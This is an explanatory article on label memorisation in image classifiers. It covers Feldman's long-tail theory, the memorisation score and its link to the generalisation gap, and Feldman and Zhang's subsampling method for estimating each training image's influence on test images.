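# Memorisation in image benchmarks: Feldman's 2020 account and the evidence that memorised atypical images improve test predictions

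## What is label memorisation, and what was the puzzle?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. It has memorised the label of a training image when it gets that image right only because the image was in its training set. A new classifier trained without the image usually gets it wrong. Neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, memorise labels on a large scale. Machine-learning courses tend to teach memorisation as the opposite of learning, but Vitaly Feldman, then a computer scientist at Google, argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that high accuracy can require it, because some of the unusual images in a training set resemble unusual images that will turn up later. Feldman and Zhang then looked for this effect in real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020).

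In a paper he posted in 2019 and presented at the theory conference STOC in 2020, Feldman defined memorisation and gave a mathematical argument about an abstract model of data. The measurements on real images are all in his paper with Chiyuan Zhang, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020.

### Three image benchmarks

An image benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled pictures, split into a training set and a test set. Developers adjust a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it labels the training pictures correctly. They then run it on the test set, which was not used in training, and report its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. The test set stands in for all the new pictures of the same sort that the network might be given, so both sets need to come from the same source.

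Feldman and Zhang used three benchmarks:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all tiny colour photographs (32 pixels by 32), in 100 classes such as "bee". That leaves 500 training images per class.
- ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, "bobsled" among them. The labels of its official test set are not public, so researchers measure test accuracy on 50,000 validation images instead.

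Some of the labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels, then showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that standard, MNIST's test set has 15 wrong labels (0.15%), CIFAR-100's has 585 (5.85%) and ImageNet's validation set has 2,916 (5.83%). Nobody checked the images that the algorithm passed over, so the true numbers are probably higher. The training sets also contain errors, as well as pictures that show almost nothing of their labelled class.

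### Why fitting everything looked like a mistake

Classical learning theory offers a good reason to leave such images wrong. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the reasoning for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The generalisation gap here is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Any training method chooses from some class of classifiers, and the capacity of that class is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is small relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability the gap is small too, whatever the data look like. There is no such guarantee if capacity is unlimited.

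In practice, this implies accepting lower training accuracy in exchange for a simpler model. The clearest case is a mislabelled training image. Fitting its wrong label raises training accuracy by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training images, but requires a more complicated model and should not improve predictions on new images. A well-tuned method should therefore not fit that label.

Feldman puts the typical training accuracy of networks in practice at 95–100%, even on datasets where test accuracy is often only 50–80%. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a vision transformer, a newer design, which reached about 93% accuracy on ImageNet's training images and about 67% on its test images.

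An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did the most to expose the conflict. Zhang, who later worked with Feldman, led the team. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, with a random one, so the labels bore no relation to the pictures. They then trained standard networks without changing the training settings, and a small version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test set. Results on ImageNet were similar. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels but had a test accuracy of 0.11%.

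Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels corrupted. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards chance as more labels were corrupted. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn whatever pattern remains in the others.

These results show that training is not limited to a small, simple part of what a network's weights could represent. If it were, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the network should have failed to fit the random labels. Such a limit therefore cannot explain why a network with far more weights than training images does well on test images. Regularisation, which includes devices such as a penalty on large weights or random cropping of the training pictures, does not explain it either. The figures of 100% and 85.75% come from runs with regularisation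 switched off, and switching it on raised test accuracy only to about 89%.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, confirmed the basic finding by training 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they became increasingly confident but contradicted one another, whereas networks trained on the true labels disagreed little. Fitting random labels evidently does not determine how a network classifies images outside the training set.

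Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this behaviour is not so mysterious, since much older methods show it too. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, can also fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well. According to Wilson, a model can be as flexible as one likes, provided it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. Long-standing theorems then bound its error on new data by its training error plus a term that grows as the fitted model becomes harder to compress. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of appeals to the simplicity of a single fitted model, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson's bounds are informative only if the preference built into them favours the models that training finds, and it is fair to ask why it should do so for natural images.

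A complete answer to that question would explain why fitting noise does so little harm, but not why the most accurate classifiers fit it at all, which is what Feldman wanted to know. Other theorists had proved that methods with perfect training accuracy can, under certain conditions, be as good as any. But Feldman and Zhang note that under the same conditions, some methods that misclassify some training examples do equally well. If memorising seemingly useless labels were merely harmless, the pursuit of test accuracy would not explain why developers so consistently end up with networks that do it.

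### The memorisation score

To make the question precise, Feldman needed a way to say how far a network's answer on a training image depends on that image. Let *S* be a training set, let $x_i$ be its *i*-th image with label $y_i$, and let *A* be the training procedure. Chance enters into training, through the starting weights for instance, so *A* produces a somewhat different classifier *h* on each run. The memorisation score is

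$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without image *i*. In words: the probability of a correct prediction when the image is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out.

In an invented example, a CIFAR-100 training image shows a bee from behind, half hidden in a flower. A laboratory trains 1,000 networks on the full training set, and 980 label the image "bee". It trains another 1,000 without that image, and only 280 do. The score is 0.98 − 0.28 = 0.70. The other 49,999 images are enough to produce the right label 28% of the time, and including this image adds 70 percentage points. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5, so this one would count. A plain close-up of a bee might drop from 99% to 97% when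 it is left out, for a score of 0.02. A bee labelled "chair" could score close to 1, because nothing else in the training set would lead a network to that answer.

The score depends on the image, the training set and the training procedure. If the half-hidden bee appeared twice in the training set, each copy would score near zero, because the other copy would still be there when one was left out. A low score also doesn't prove that a network classifies the image correctly, since an image that it gets wrong whether or not the image is in its training set scores zero too. Computing the scores directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images, so Feldman and Zhang estimate them from networks trained on random subsets of the data.

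### Memorisation and the generalisation gap

One fact about the scores comes almost free. Feldman's lemma states that the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over training sets from the same source:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)\right]=\mathbb{E}[\text{training accuracy}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{test accuracy}].$$

To see why, average each half of the definition over all the training images. With every image included, the average probability of a correct prediction is just the training accuracy. With image *i* left out, the classifier has never met it, and because it comes from the same source as the others it serves as a test image. The average of the second half is therefore test accuracy. Strictly, it is the test accuracy of networks trained on *n* − 1 images, but Feldman notes that the difference is typically below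 1/*n*. (The paper prints the lemma in terms of error rates and has the two in reverse order; the order here follows from the definition.)

Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 network on the full CIFAR-100 training set, and it reached 76.06% test accuracy. Subtracting this from the training accuracy of about 100% gives an average memorisation score close to 0.24. The same subtraction works for the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2016, but only approximately, because the lemma concerns expectations.

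| Benchmark and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Implied average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels, no regularisation | 100.0% | 85.75% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100.0% | 9.78% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, true labels, no regularisation | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, true labels, with regularisation | 92.18% | 77.84% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.95 |

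The two ImageNet rows with true labels show the risk of reading too much into the lemma, because the network with the lower average score does far better on test images. A wide gap does mean a lot of memorisation, but this follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show whether the memorised labels were useful. The average also doesn't show how memorisation is distributed. The average would be 0.24 if 24% of the labels had a score of 1 and the rest had 0, or if every label had a score of 0.24. Distinguishing these cases requires scores for individual images.

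### Other things that go by the same name

"Memorisation" had no agreed technical meaning before Feldman's definition, and people still use the word for several different things. In *SoK*, a survey of the competing definitions, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) object in particular to treating it as a synonym for overfitting, by which they mean that a model's performance on unseen data gets worse as training goes on. A network can memorise thousands of labels without this decline.

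Label memorisation is different from verbatim reproduction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models and diffusion models, which generate images, can reproduce personal or proprietary material from their training data. The classifiers in Feldman and Zhang's experiments only assign pictures to classes. A score of 0.70 for the half-hidden bee means that predicting its label correctly depends on having that picture in the training set, but it doesn't imply that anyone could recover the picture from the classifier. Feldman's score measures only label memorisation, though he acknowledges that neural networks memorise much more than labels.

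Label memorisation is also distinct from test leakage, where test questions or images appear in the training data. Leakage inflates test accuracy because the test no longer consists of new cases. The memorisation score is calculated without test images, and it can be high for thousands of training images even when nothing has leaked. The two can overlap in practice, because CIFAR-100 contains many training images that are nearly identical to a test image. Memorising the label of one of these near-duplicates produces a correct answer on the test, but this has little to do with rare kinds of image.

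## Why would memorising a rare example help on unseen ones?

Memorising the label of one odd photograph can improve predictions on new photographs if some of them resemble it. Feldman's explanation, which Feldman and Zhang call the long tail theory, is about how often that happens. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs. The class "bird" might include pigeons on pavements, gulls in flight and kiwis seen from behind, with hundreds of training images of the pigeons and only one of the kiwis.

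Natural data tend to have a long tail of rare subpopulations that together make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman's evidence comes from collections with unusually detailed annotations, such as the SUN collection of scenes, where the ways a bus or a person can be visible follow this pattern. A long tail does not require imbalance between classes, so each class in CIFAR-100 could have one even though the classes are all the same size.

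A training set of *n* images from such a source will contain many singletons, each the only image from its subpopulation. Suppose the kiwi is a singleton, and nothing else in the training set would lead a learner (a training procedure) to the label "bird". The learner can either memorise the label or guess whenever a kiwi appears. The accuracy lost by guessing depends on how common such kiwis are. If their frequency is around 1/*n*, the image is atypical, and getting all future kiwis wrong lowers accuracy by about 1/*n*. That loss is tiny for one subpopulation, but there may be thousands like it. If their frequency is far lower, say 1/*n*², the image is an outlier, and memorising its label has no noticeable benefit.

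A learner cannot tell from a single example whether its subpopulation has frequency 1/*n* (an atypical example) or 1/*n*² (an outlier). A subpopulation with frequency 1/*n* has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in *n* draws. Any particular subpopulation with frequency 1/*n*² has only about a 1/*n* chance, but there can be so many of these that plenty still appear once. To benefit from the atypical examples, a learner therefore has to memorise the outliers too.

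Feldman gives the example of a two-class problem in which half of the data comes from *n*/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/*n* and the other half from *n*²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/*n*². A training set of 50,000 would contain about 9,200 atypical examples, each the only one from a subpopulation of the first kind, and about 25,000 outliers from the second kind. Guessing on all of them would lower accuracy by about 9 percentage points, almost entirely because of the atypical ones. A learner with a list of the true frequencies could avoid memorising the outliers and lose at most 1/*n* in accuracy. Without the list, it has to memorise about 34,200 labels to be sure of including the 9,200 atypical ones.

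The same example shows where the classical advice against fitting odd images goes wrong. A bound on test error that assumes nothing about frequencies has to hold even if every singleton is an outlier, in which case memorising singletons doesn't help. Anyone who used the bound to decide how much to memorise would therefore not fit any of them.

### The cost of an unfitted singleton

The formal model keeps only the frequencies and labels of images. There are *N* points, each standing for a subpopulation. Feldman represents ignorance about the frequencies with a list of *N* possible values, called the prior. Each point independently gets a random value from the list, and the values are then rescaled to add up to 1. The labelling of the points comes from some probability distribution, independently of the frequencies. The learner receives *n* labelled points and has to label a fresh one. Its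 error is the probability of mislabelling it, averaged over the possible frequencies, labellings and training sets, and over any randomness in training.

The main result, for singletons, is

$$\text{error}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ does not fit}].$$

Here opt is the lowest average error that any learner could achieve from the same amount of data. A learner *A* fails to fit a singleton if the resulting classifier gives it a different label from the one in the training set. The price of each failure is

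$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where α is the frequency of a point and the expectation runs over the frequencies that the prior produces. Each factor has a simple meaning:

- The factor α in the denominator is the probability that one particular training draw hits the point.
- The factor (1 − α)^(*n*−1) is the probability that the other *n* − 1 draws all miss it. Multiplying the two by *n* gives the probability that the point appears exactly once, but the *n* cancels from the fraction.
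- The extra α in the numerator is the probability that a test draw hits the same point.

τ1 is the average frequency of a point, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Frequent points add little to this average because they seldom appear only once, and extremely rare points add little because they rarely reappear.

The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent, which means the training labels carry no information about the frequencies. The expected error is therefore the sum, over all points, of the probability of a wrong prediction times the point's expected frequency given the training data. That expected frequency is τ1 for every singleton. The labels in this basic version are all correct, so a singleton adds nothing to the error if it is fitted and τ1 if it isn't. The full theorem has similar terms for points that appear twice, three times and so on. The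 best strategy is to memorise every label in the training set and choose the most probable label everywhere else, which doesn't require knowing the prior over frequencies.

### A worked example with a Zipf distribution

In a Zipf distribution, the standard example of a long tail, the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations and *n* = 50,000 training examples. The most common subpopulation makes up almost 9% of the data, and the rarest has a frequency of about 0.09/*n*.

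Putting these frequencies into the formula gives a τ1 of about 0.47/*n*, so the average singleton comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of about half of 1/*n*. About 17% of the training examples, or some 8,500, are singletons. Their subpopulations therefore make up about 0.17*n* × 0.47/*n*, or 8%, of test cases.

The loss in accuracy is smaller than that 8%, because a learner that doesn't memorise a label can still guess it. If the labels are unpredictable and spread evenly over ten classes, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so a learner that fits singletons no better than chance loses 0.9 × 8%, or about 7 percentage points. The optimal error also depends on the number of classes, because even the best learner can only guess on subpopulations that are missing from the training set. These make up about 17% of test cases, so the optimal error is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%.

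| | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a guess is wrong | 50% | 90% |
| Optimal error, from the 17% of test cases in unseen subpopulations | 8.5% | about 15% |
| Extra error from guessing on singletons, whose subpopulations make up 8% of test cases | 4 points | about 7 points |

Much of the memorising in this example provides little benefit. About 57% of the singletons come from subpopulations with frequencies below 1/(3*n*), and memorising them provides only about 22% of the total benefit.

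The 7 points follow from an assumed Zipf distribution, an assumed number of subpopulations and the assumption that only the singleton itself gives any clue to its label. They are not a prediction for CIFAR-100, although it also has 50,000 training images.

### From fitting to memorising

The inequality counts labels that a learner fails to fit, and fitting a label does not always mean memorising it. The memorisation score connects the two, because its definition implies that the probability of getting an example wrong after training on it equals the probability of getting it wrong when the example is left out of training, minus the score.

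With ten equally likely labels, a learner that has not seen a singleton gets it wrong 90% of the time. To fit it every time, the learner needs a memorisation score of 0.9. If none of its scores can exceed 0.5, it will still get each singleton wrong at least 40% of the time. In the Zipf example, this would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

The argument for memorisation applies only when a label is hard to predict from the other training images. If they already make the label predictable, the learner can fit it with a memorisation score near zero. Feldman points out that the difficulty can be computational, because a simple rule may exist that no practical algorithm would find.

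### When the label is wrong

The basic model has no labelling errors, but image benchmarks do. To include them, Feldman considers how much more likely a singleton's observed label is to be correct than any other label, given all the training data. Call this margin κ. Each unfitted singleton then costs at least κτ1 instead of τ1. (The paper's formula for the margin prints "min" where it evidently means "max".)

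Suppose a careless annotator replaces 10% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with labels picked at random. If a singleton's label was unpredictable beforehand, the observed label is correct with probability 91%, and each of the other nine with probability 1%. The margin between them is 0.9, so in the Zipf example leaving a singleton unfitted adds about 0.42/*n* to the expected test error instead of 0.47/*n*. Replacing half of the labels would reduce the margin to 0.5, but fitting would still be the better choice.

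This argument supports fitting singletons as a general policy, and does not imply that each wrong label is useful. In the earlier invented example, networks that had not trained on the half-hidden bee labelled it correctly 28% of the time. If its training label were "chair", a network that memorised the label would tend to call similar bees chairs, and would lose even that 28% success rate. But the learner cannot tell in advance which singleton labels are wrong, and refusing to memorise any singletons would lose more accuracy than memorising them all.

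The policy fails for a mislabelled example whose subpopulation is well represented. If someone labels a plain close-up of a bee "chair", hundreds of other close-ups make "bee" the more probable label, so fitting "chair" has no benefit and can do harm. The same is true of singletons if labelling is so unreliable that another label is more probable than the observed one. Li and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when the noise rate is high.

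Feldman argues that benchmarks are on the favourable side of this line, because few of their labels are wrong and the wrong ones mostly belong to atypical images. Northcutt and colleagues found error rates of about 6% in the test sets of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which supports the claim that few labels are wrong but does not show whether the errors are concentrated among atypical images.

Noise plays a similar role in a rather different theory. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, study linear regression with at least as many parameters as training examples. They count a model as memorising if its average squared error on the training data is far below the variance of the noise, σ². The learner has a prior over the signal, the part of the outcomes that is not noise, and they derive two thresholds from this prior. One is the signal's variance. The other measures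 the prior's width on a fine scale, and is small if the prior is sharply concentrated around some simple structure. Every near-optimal method must memorise when σ² is well below the fine-scale width, and must avoid memorising when σ² is well above the signal's variance.

For a bell-shaped prior, the two thresholds coincide. With a signal variance of 1, the best method has a training error of σ⁴/(1 + σ²), which is about 9% of the noise level when σ² is 0.1 and about 91% when σ² is 10. For other priors, the best amount of fitting can rise and fall irregularly between the thresholds. The model shows that the need to memorise can disappear when there is more noise or more known structure, but it has no subpopulations, so it doesn't confirm the long-tail theory.

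### From single points to photographs

In the basic model, a test case can be the same point as a training example. With photographs, the chance of meeting exactly the same image again is practically zero, so a classifier's answer on a training image has no direct effect on its test accuracy. One could alter any classifier to get all its training images wrong, or all of them right, without changing its accuracy on new images.

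To extend the argument to unseen images, Feldman assumes that predictions are coupled. After training on a single image from a subpopulation, the learner's prediction on that image must resemble its prediction on a random other member. The strength of the coupling is a number λ1 between 0 and 1, and the probability of any given prediction may differ between the two images by at most 1 − λ1. If λ1 is 0.8 and networks label the training bee a bee 98% of the time, they must label other bees of its kind correctly at least 78% of the time. Each unfitted singleton then adds λ1τ1 to the expected error, which is zero if the learner's prediction on the training image has no bearing on similar images.

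Feldman proves that some simple methods have strong coupling. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. If every member of a subpopulation is closer to all the other members than to any outsider, one training example determines the label the classifier gives to all of them, and λ1 is 1. Certain linear classifiers also have strong coupling when the data has very many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated to each other. In Feldman's example, the number of dimensions grows roughly as the square of the number of training examples.

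Feldman argues only by analogy that neural networks probably have some coupling too, because their final layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers. The coupling could fail if a network recognised a training photograph by an accidental detail, such as a speck in the corner, and learned nothing about similar photographs. The theory does not rule this out, and only experiments on networks can show how often it happens.

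Memorisation might also help with test cases that do not closely resemble any training example. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analyse a linear model in which some features are common but most are rare. Each input combines only a few features, and most inputs have no more than one rare feature. They prove that a model can learn certain rare features from a single appearance each, then predict well on inputs that combine several of them for the first time. With noisy labels, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of such features.

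Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up three handwritten digits from MNIST, with 9 as the rarest digit. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on new combinations, while a network that processed all three images as one input did much worse. In another test, they added handwritten characters from another collection, Omniglot, and showed each kind of character exactly once in training. Networks that had memorised the training data could handle new sums involving two of these characters, but they did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation. Because the tasks are artificial, they show that this benefit is possible but not that it matters on ImageNet.

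### What the argument depends on

Feldman's theory depends on each class containing distinct subpopulations. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* that much of the earlier work on harmless overfitting, where memorising is optional, models each class as a single noisy subpopulation.

They then add a rare subpopulation. One class forms a single cluster. The other has a main cluster on one side of it and a small cluster on the opposite side, with all three along the same line. A linear classifier can draw only one boundary, so it gets most of the small cluster wrong, however far apart the clusters are. If the small cluster makes up 10% of its class, these errors make up about 5% of all predictions. A classifier that models both clusters can bring its error close to zero, though its advantage shrinks as the small cluster gets smaller. This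 supports the claim that ignoring rare groups reduces accuracy, but it is weaker support for memorisation. A cluster with 10% of a class supplies many training examples, so a flexible classifier could learn it without depending on any single one.

The tail must also contain enough subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*, as having many singletons is not sufficient. Feldman proves that τ1 is at least 1/(5*n*) times the share of the data in subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3*n*) and 2/*n*. This bound is loose. In the Zipf example it gives only about 0.03/*n*, while the actual value is 0.47/*n*. But he also proves a converse, that τ1 is negligible if the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/*n*.

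For instance, suppose that half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies below 1/(2*n*²), and the other half from common ones that each supply at least 25 or so of the 50,000 training examples on average. About half of the training set would then consist of singletons, yet failing to fit any of them would reduce accuracy by at most 1/*n*. Whether memorisation helps therefore depends on how the rare subpopulations are distributed, and collecting more data changes the answer because it lowers the critical frequency, 1/*n*. Some evidence from whole classes fits this account. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation on a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes, the network failed on classes with fewer than 80 training images, and the effects on larger classes were mixed.

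A more doubtful assumption is that the learner cannot tell atypical examples from outliers. This holds in the model because its points have no features that could hint at their frequency, but photographs do have such features. An image so blurred that it shows nothing recognisable is probably an outlier, and a learner that could spot such images might skip memorising them with little loss of accuracy. To that extent, the theorem overstates how much useless material an accurate classifier has to memorise, though it still applies to images without such clues.

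The theorem also doesn't establish how well any actual network performs. It gives a lower limit on the error of learners that leave singletons unfitted but, as Bolatov and colleagues point out, no upper limit on the error of those that fit them. A network could therefore memorise every training example and still be far from optimal.

We also can't check the inequality directly on a dataset, because its terms are averages over the many problems that the prior might produce, and CIFAR-100 is only one problem. For any single problem with a fixed correct labelling, some classifier labels everything correctly without having memorised anything, because in principle someone could have written it down in advance. Memorising is necessary only when the problem isn't known beforehand.

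Calculating τ1 for a real benchmark would also require a list of its subpopulations and their frequencies. No such list exists for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and according to Feldman the relevant groups need not match human categories, since they depend on how the learner represents images. Li and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets. Researchers can still test one consequence of the theory, that some memorised training images should improve predictions on similar test images. Feldman and Zhang later looked for this effect.

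### Memorising whole inputs

Later theory makes a stronger claim, about memorising the inputs themselves. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, including Feldman, 2021) asks how much information an accurate model must contain about its training examples. It measures this by what an observer who already knew the true data distribution could still learn about the training set from the model, so only details specific to the training examples count, not general knowledge about the task.

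In one task studied by Brown and colleagues, every example is a string of *d* bits. Each subpopulation fixes the values of a few randomly chosen positions, and coin flips determine the rest. A new example from the subpopulation will match an old one at the fixed positions, but a single example is not enough to identify those positions. Brown and colleagues prove that any near-optimal learner must retain a constant fraction of all the *nd* bits in the training set, most of them irrelevant to the task. In another task, predicting the next bit of a sequence, such a learner must retain nearly everything about a large subset of the examples. This resembles the argument about singleton labels, but here the learner has to keep useless details inside an example because it cannot distinguish them from the useful ones.

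A CIFAR-100 label takes fewer than seven bits to record, while an uncompressed CIFAR-100 image takes 24,576, so having to memorise labels does not imply having to retain whole images. Brown and colleagues also assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for images and language. Their result is about the information a model contains and does not establish that an attacker could extract it efficiently.

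*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to subpopulations with more than one training example. The learner must decide whether a new point belongs to a cluster, given *n* examples from that cluster. For bell-shaped clusters in *d* dimensions, it must memorise on the order of *d*/*n* bits, so ten examples reduce the requirement to about a tenth. For the bit strings of 2021, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as *d*/4ⁿ, so three examples reduce it by a factor of about 16 compared with one. Simple algorithms come close to both limits, at least while *n* is small compared with *d*. For bell-shaped clusters, the need to memorise inputs therefore extends well beyond subpopulations with a single example.

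Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, offer mathematical tools that can strengthen and generalise existing results on whether models retain specific training examples. But whether memorisation is necessary depends on how it is defined. Earlier work found problems where an adversary can identify much of the training set of any accurate learner. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows how to replace a learner that memorises in this sense with one that does not, by projecting and compressing its output, with comparable generalisation error.

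## How is the influence of one training image on one test image measured?

The long tail theory predicts that memorising one training image will sometimes improve predictions on a similar test image. To find such cases, Feldman and Zhang estimated influence, which is the change in the probability of a correct prediction on a given test image when the training set loses one particular image. For a training procedure *A*, a training set *S*, its *i*-th image and a test image *x* with label *y*, grouped as *z* = (*x*, *y*), the influence is

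$$\operatorname{infl}(A,S,i,z)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x)=y]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x)=y].$$

Influence can be negative, for instance when the training image is mislabelled.

If *z* is training image *i* itself instead of a test image, the formula gives the memorisation score. This score is therefore an image's influence on itself, so any method that estimates influence also yields memorisation scores.

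### The cost of leaving out one image at a time

The most direct way to apply the definition is to remove one training image, train many networks on the rest, count how many classify each test image correctly, then put the image back and repeat with the next. Each network is either right or wrong on a given test image, so estimating the probability of a correct answer with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs. Doing this for all *n* training images takes about *n*/σ² runs.

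For CIFAR-100, with *n* = 50,000 and σ = 0.1, that is 5 million runs. Because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 1/4, 25 runs per image would be enough, which reduces the total to 1.25 million. One CIFAR-100 run took Feldman and Zhang about four hours on one graphics processor (160 passes through the data at 90 seconds each), so 1.25 million runs would take about 570 years on that processor.

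Even then, the estimates would be too rough to use. An influence of 0.15 would be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and about 7% of pairs with no influence would reach it by chance. Feldman and Zhang mention that Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot had earlier tried to find influential pairs on MNIST by direct leave-one-out and failed, although MNIST does contain such pairs.

### One batch of models for every pair

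Feldman and Zhang's solution is to leave out many images at once, at random. They estimate a slightly different quantity, the subsampled influence:

$$\operatorname{infl}_m(A,S,i,z)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\operatorname{infl}(A,S_{I\cup\{i\}},i,z)\right],$$

where *I* is a random set of *m* − 1 other training images, and $S_{I\cup\{i\}}$ is the training set that consists of those images and image *i*. As in the original definition, the comparison is between training with and without a single image. The difference is that the remaining images are a random part of the training set instead of all of it, and that the result is an average over many such random parts.

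The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw *t* random subsets of the training set, each with *m* images. Feldman and Zhang set *m* to 0.7*n*, so each CIFAR-100 subset has 35,000 of the 50,000 images.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training image, divide the *t* models into those that trained on it and those that did not. Subtract the share of correct predictions on that image in the group without it from the share in the group with it. The result is the estimated memorisation score.
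4. Keep the same two groups and make the same subtraction for each test image. The result is the estimated influence of the training image on that test image.

Only the second step takes a lot of computation. The last two steps count correct predictions, using only a record of which images each model trained on and which training and test images it labelled correctly. For 4,000 CIFAR-100 models, this record has 440 million yes-or-no entries and would fit into 55 megabytes. It is enough to calculate 50,000 memorisation scores and 500 million influence values.

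The two groups of models differ in many images besides the one under study, but the effects of those other images average out. This is because the subsets are random, so any other training image is practically as likely to appear in one group as in the other. A randomised medical trial works the same way. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *Datamodels* that researchers in causal inference would call the result an average treatment effect, where the treatment is training on the image. Each model is used in 50,000 such trials, one for every training image.

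Strictly, the definition requires the models without image *i* to train on *m* − 1 images, and the version of the algorithm in Feldman and Zhang's proof trains half of its models on subsets of that size. In practice, Feldman and Zhang use subsets of size *m* throughout, because a model trained on 34,999 images is essentially the same as one trained on 35,000. This doubles the efficiency.

They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, where each run took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, they trained 2,000. Training on small images has since become much faster. By 2022 Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 small networks a day, each on half of CIFAR-10, using one machine with eight newer processors.

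### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory trains 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 in this way. The half-hidden bee from the earlier example will be in the training subsets of about 2,800 models and missing from the other 1,200 or so. A test image shows another bee from behind, in a different flower. The counts below are invented.

| | 2,800 models trained with the half-hidden bee | 1,200 models trained without it | Difference |
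|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the half-hidden bee itself | 2,716 (97%) | 300 (25%) | 0.72 (memorisation score) |
| Correct on the test bee | 1,764 (63%) | 540 (45%) | 0.18 (influence) |

The memorisation score of 0.72 is close to the 0.70 the laboratory got earlier by leaving out only this image. The two scores can differ slightly because the models here also lack 30% of the other images. The influence of 0.18 means training on the half-hidden bee raises the chance of a correct answer on the test bee by 18 percentage points. To study another training image, the laboratory would divide the same 4,000 models into two different groups.

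In this example, as is typical, the memorisation score depends mostly on the models trained without the image, because nearly all the models trained with it classify it correctly. Feldman and Zhang point out that a score that Jiang and colleagues developed independently, which uses only the models trained without the image, usually equals one minus their own memorisation estimate.

### Why 70%?

A larger subset makes each model more like one trained on the full data, but leaves fewer models trained without any given image. The table shows this trade-off for 4,000 models. Its standard errors are the largest possible, which occur when predictions are correct half of the time.

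| Share of the training set in each subset | Models with a given image | Models without it | Largest standard error of an influence | Runs needed for the same precision, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 70% | 2,800 | 1,200 | 0.017 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3,600 | 400 | 0.026 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 3,960 | 40 | 0.079 | 25 |

If each subset left out only one image, most images would appear in all 4,000 subsets, and measuring every image's influence would take as much computation as direct leave-one-out.

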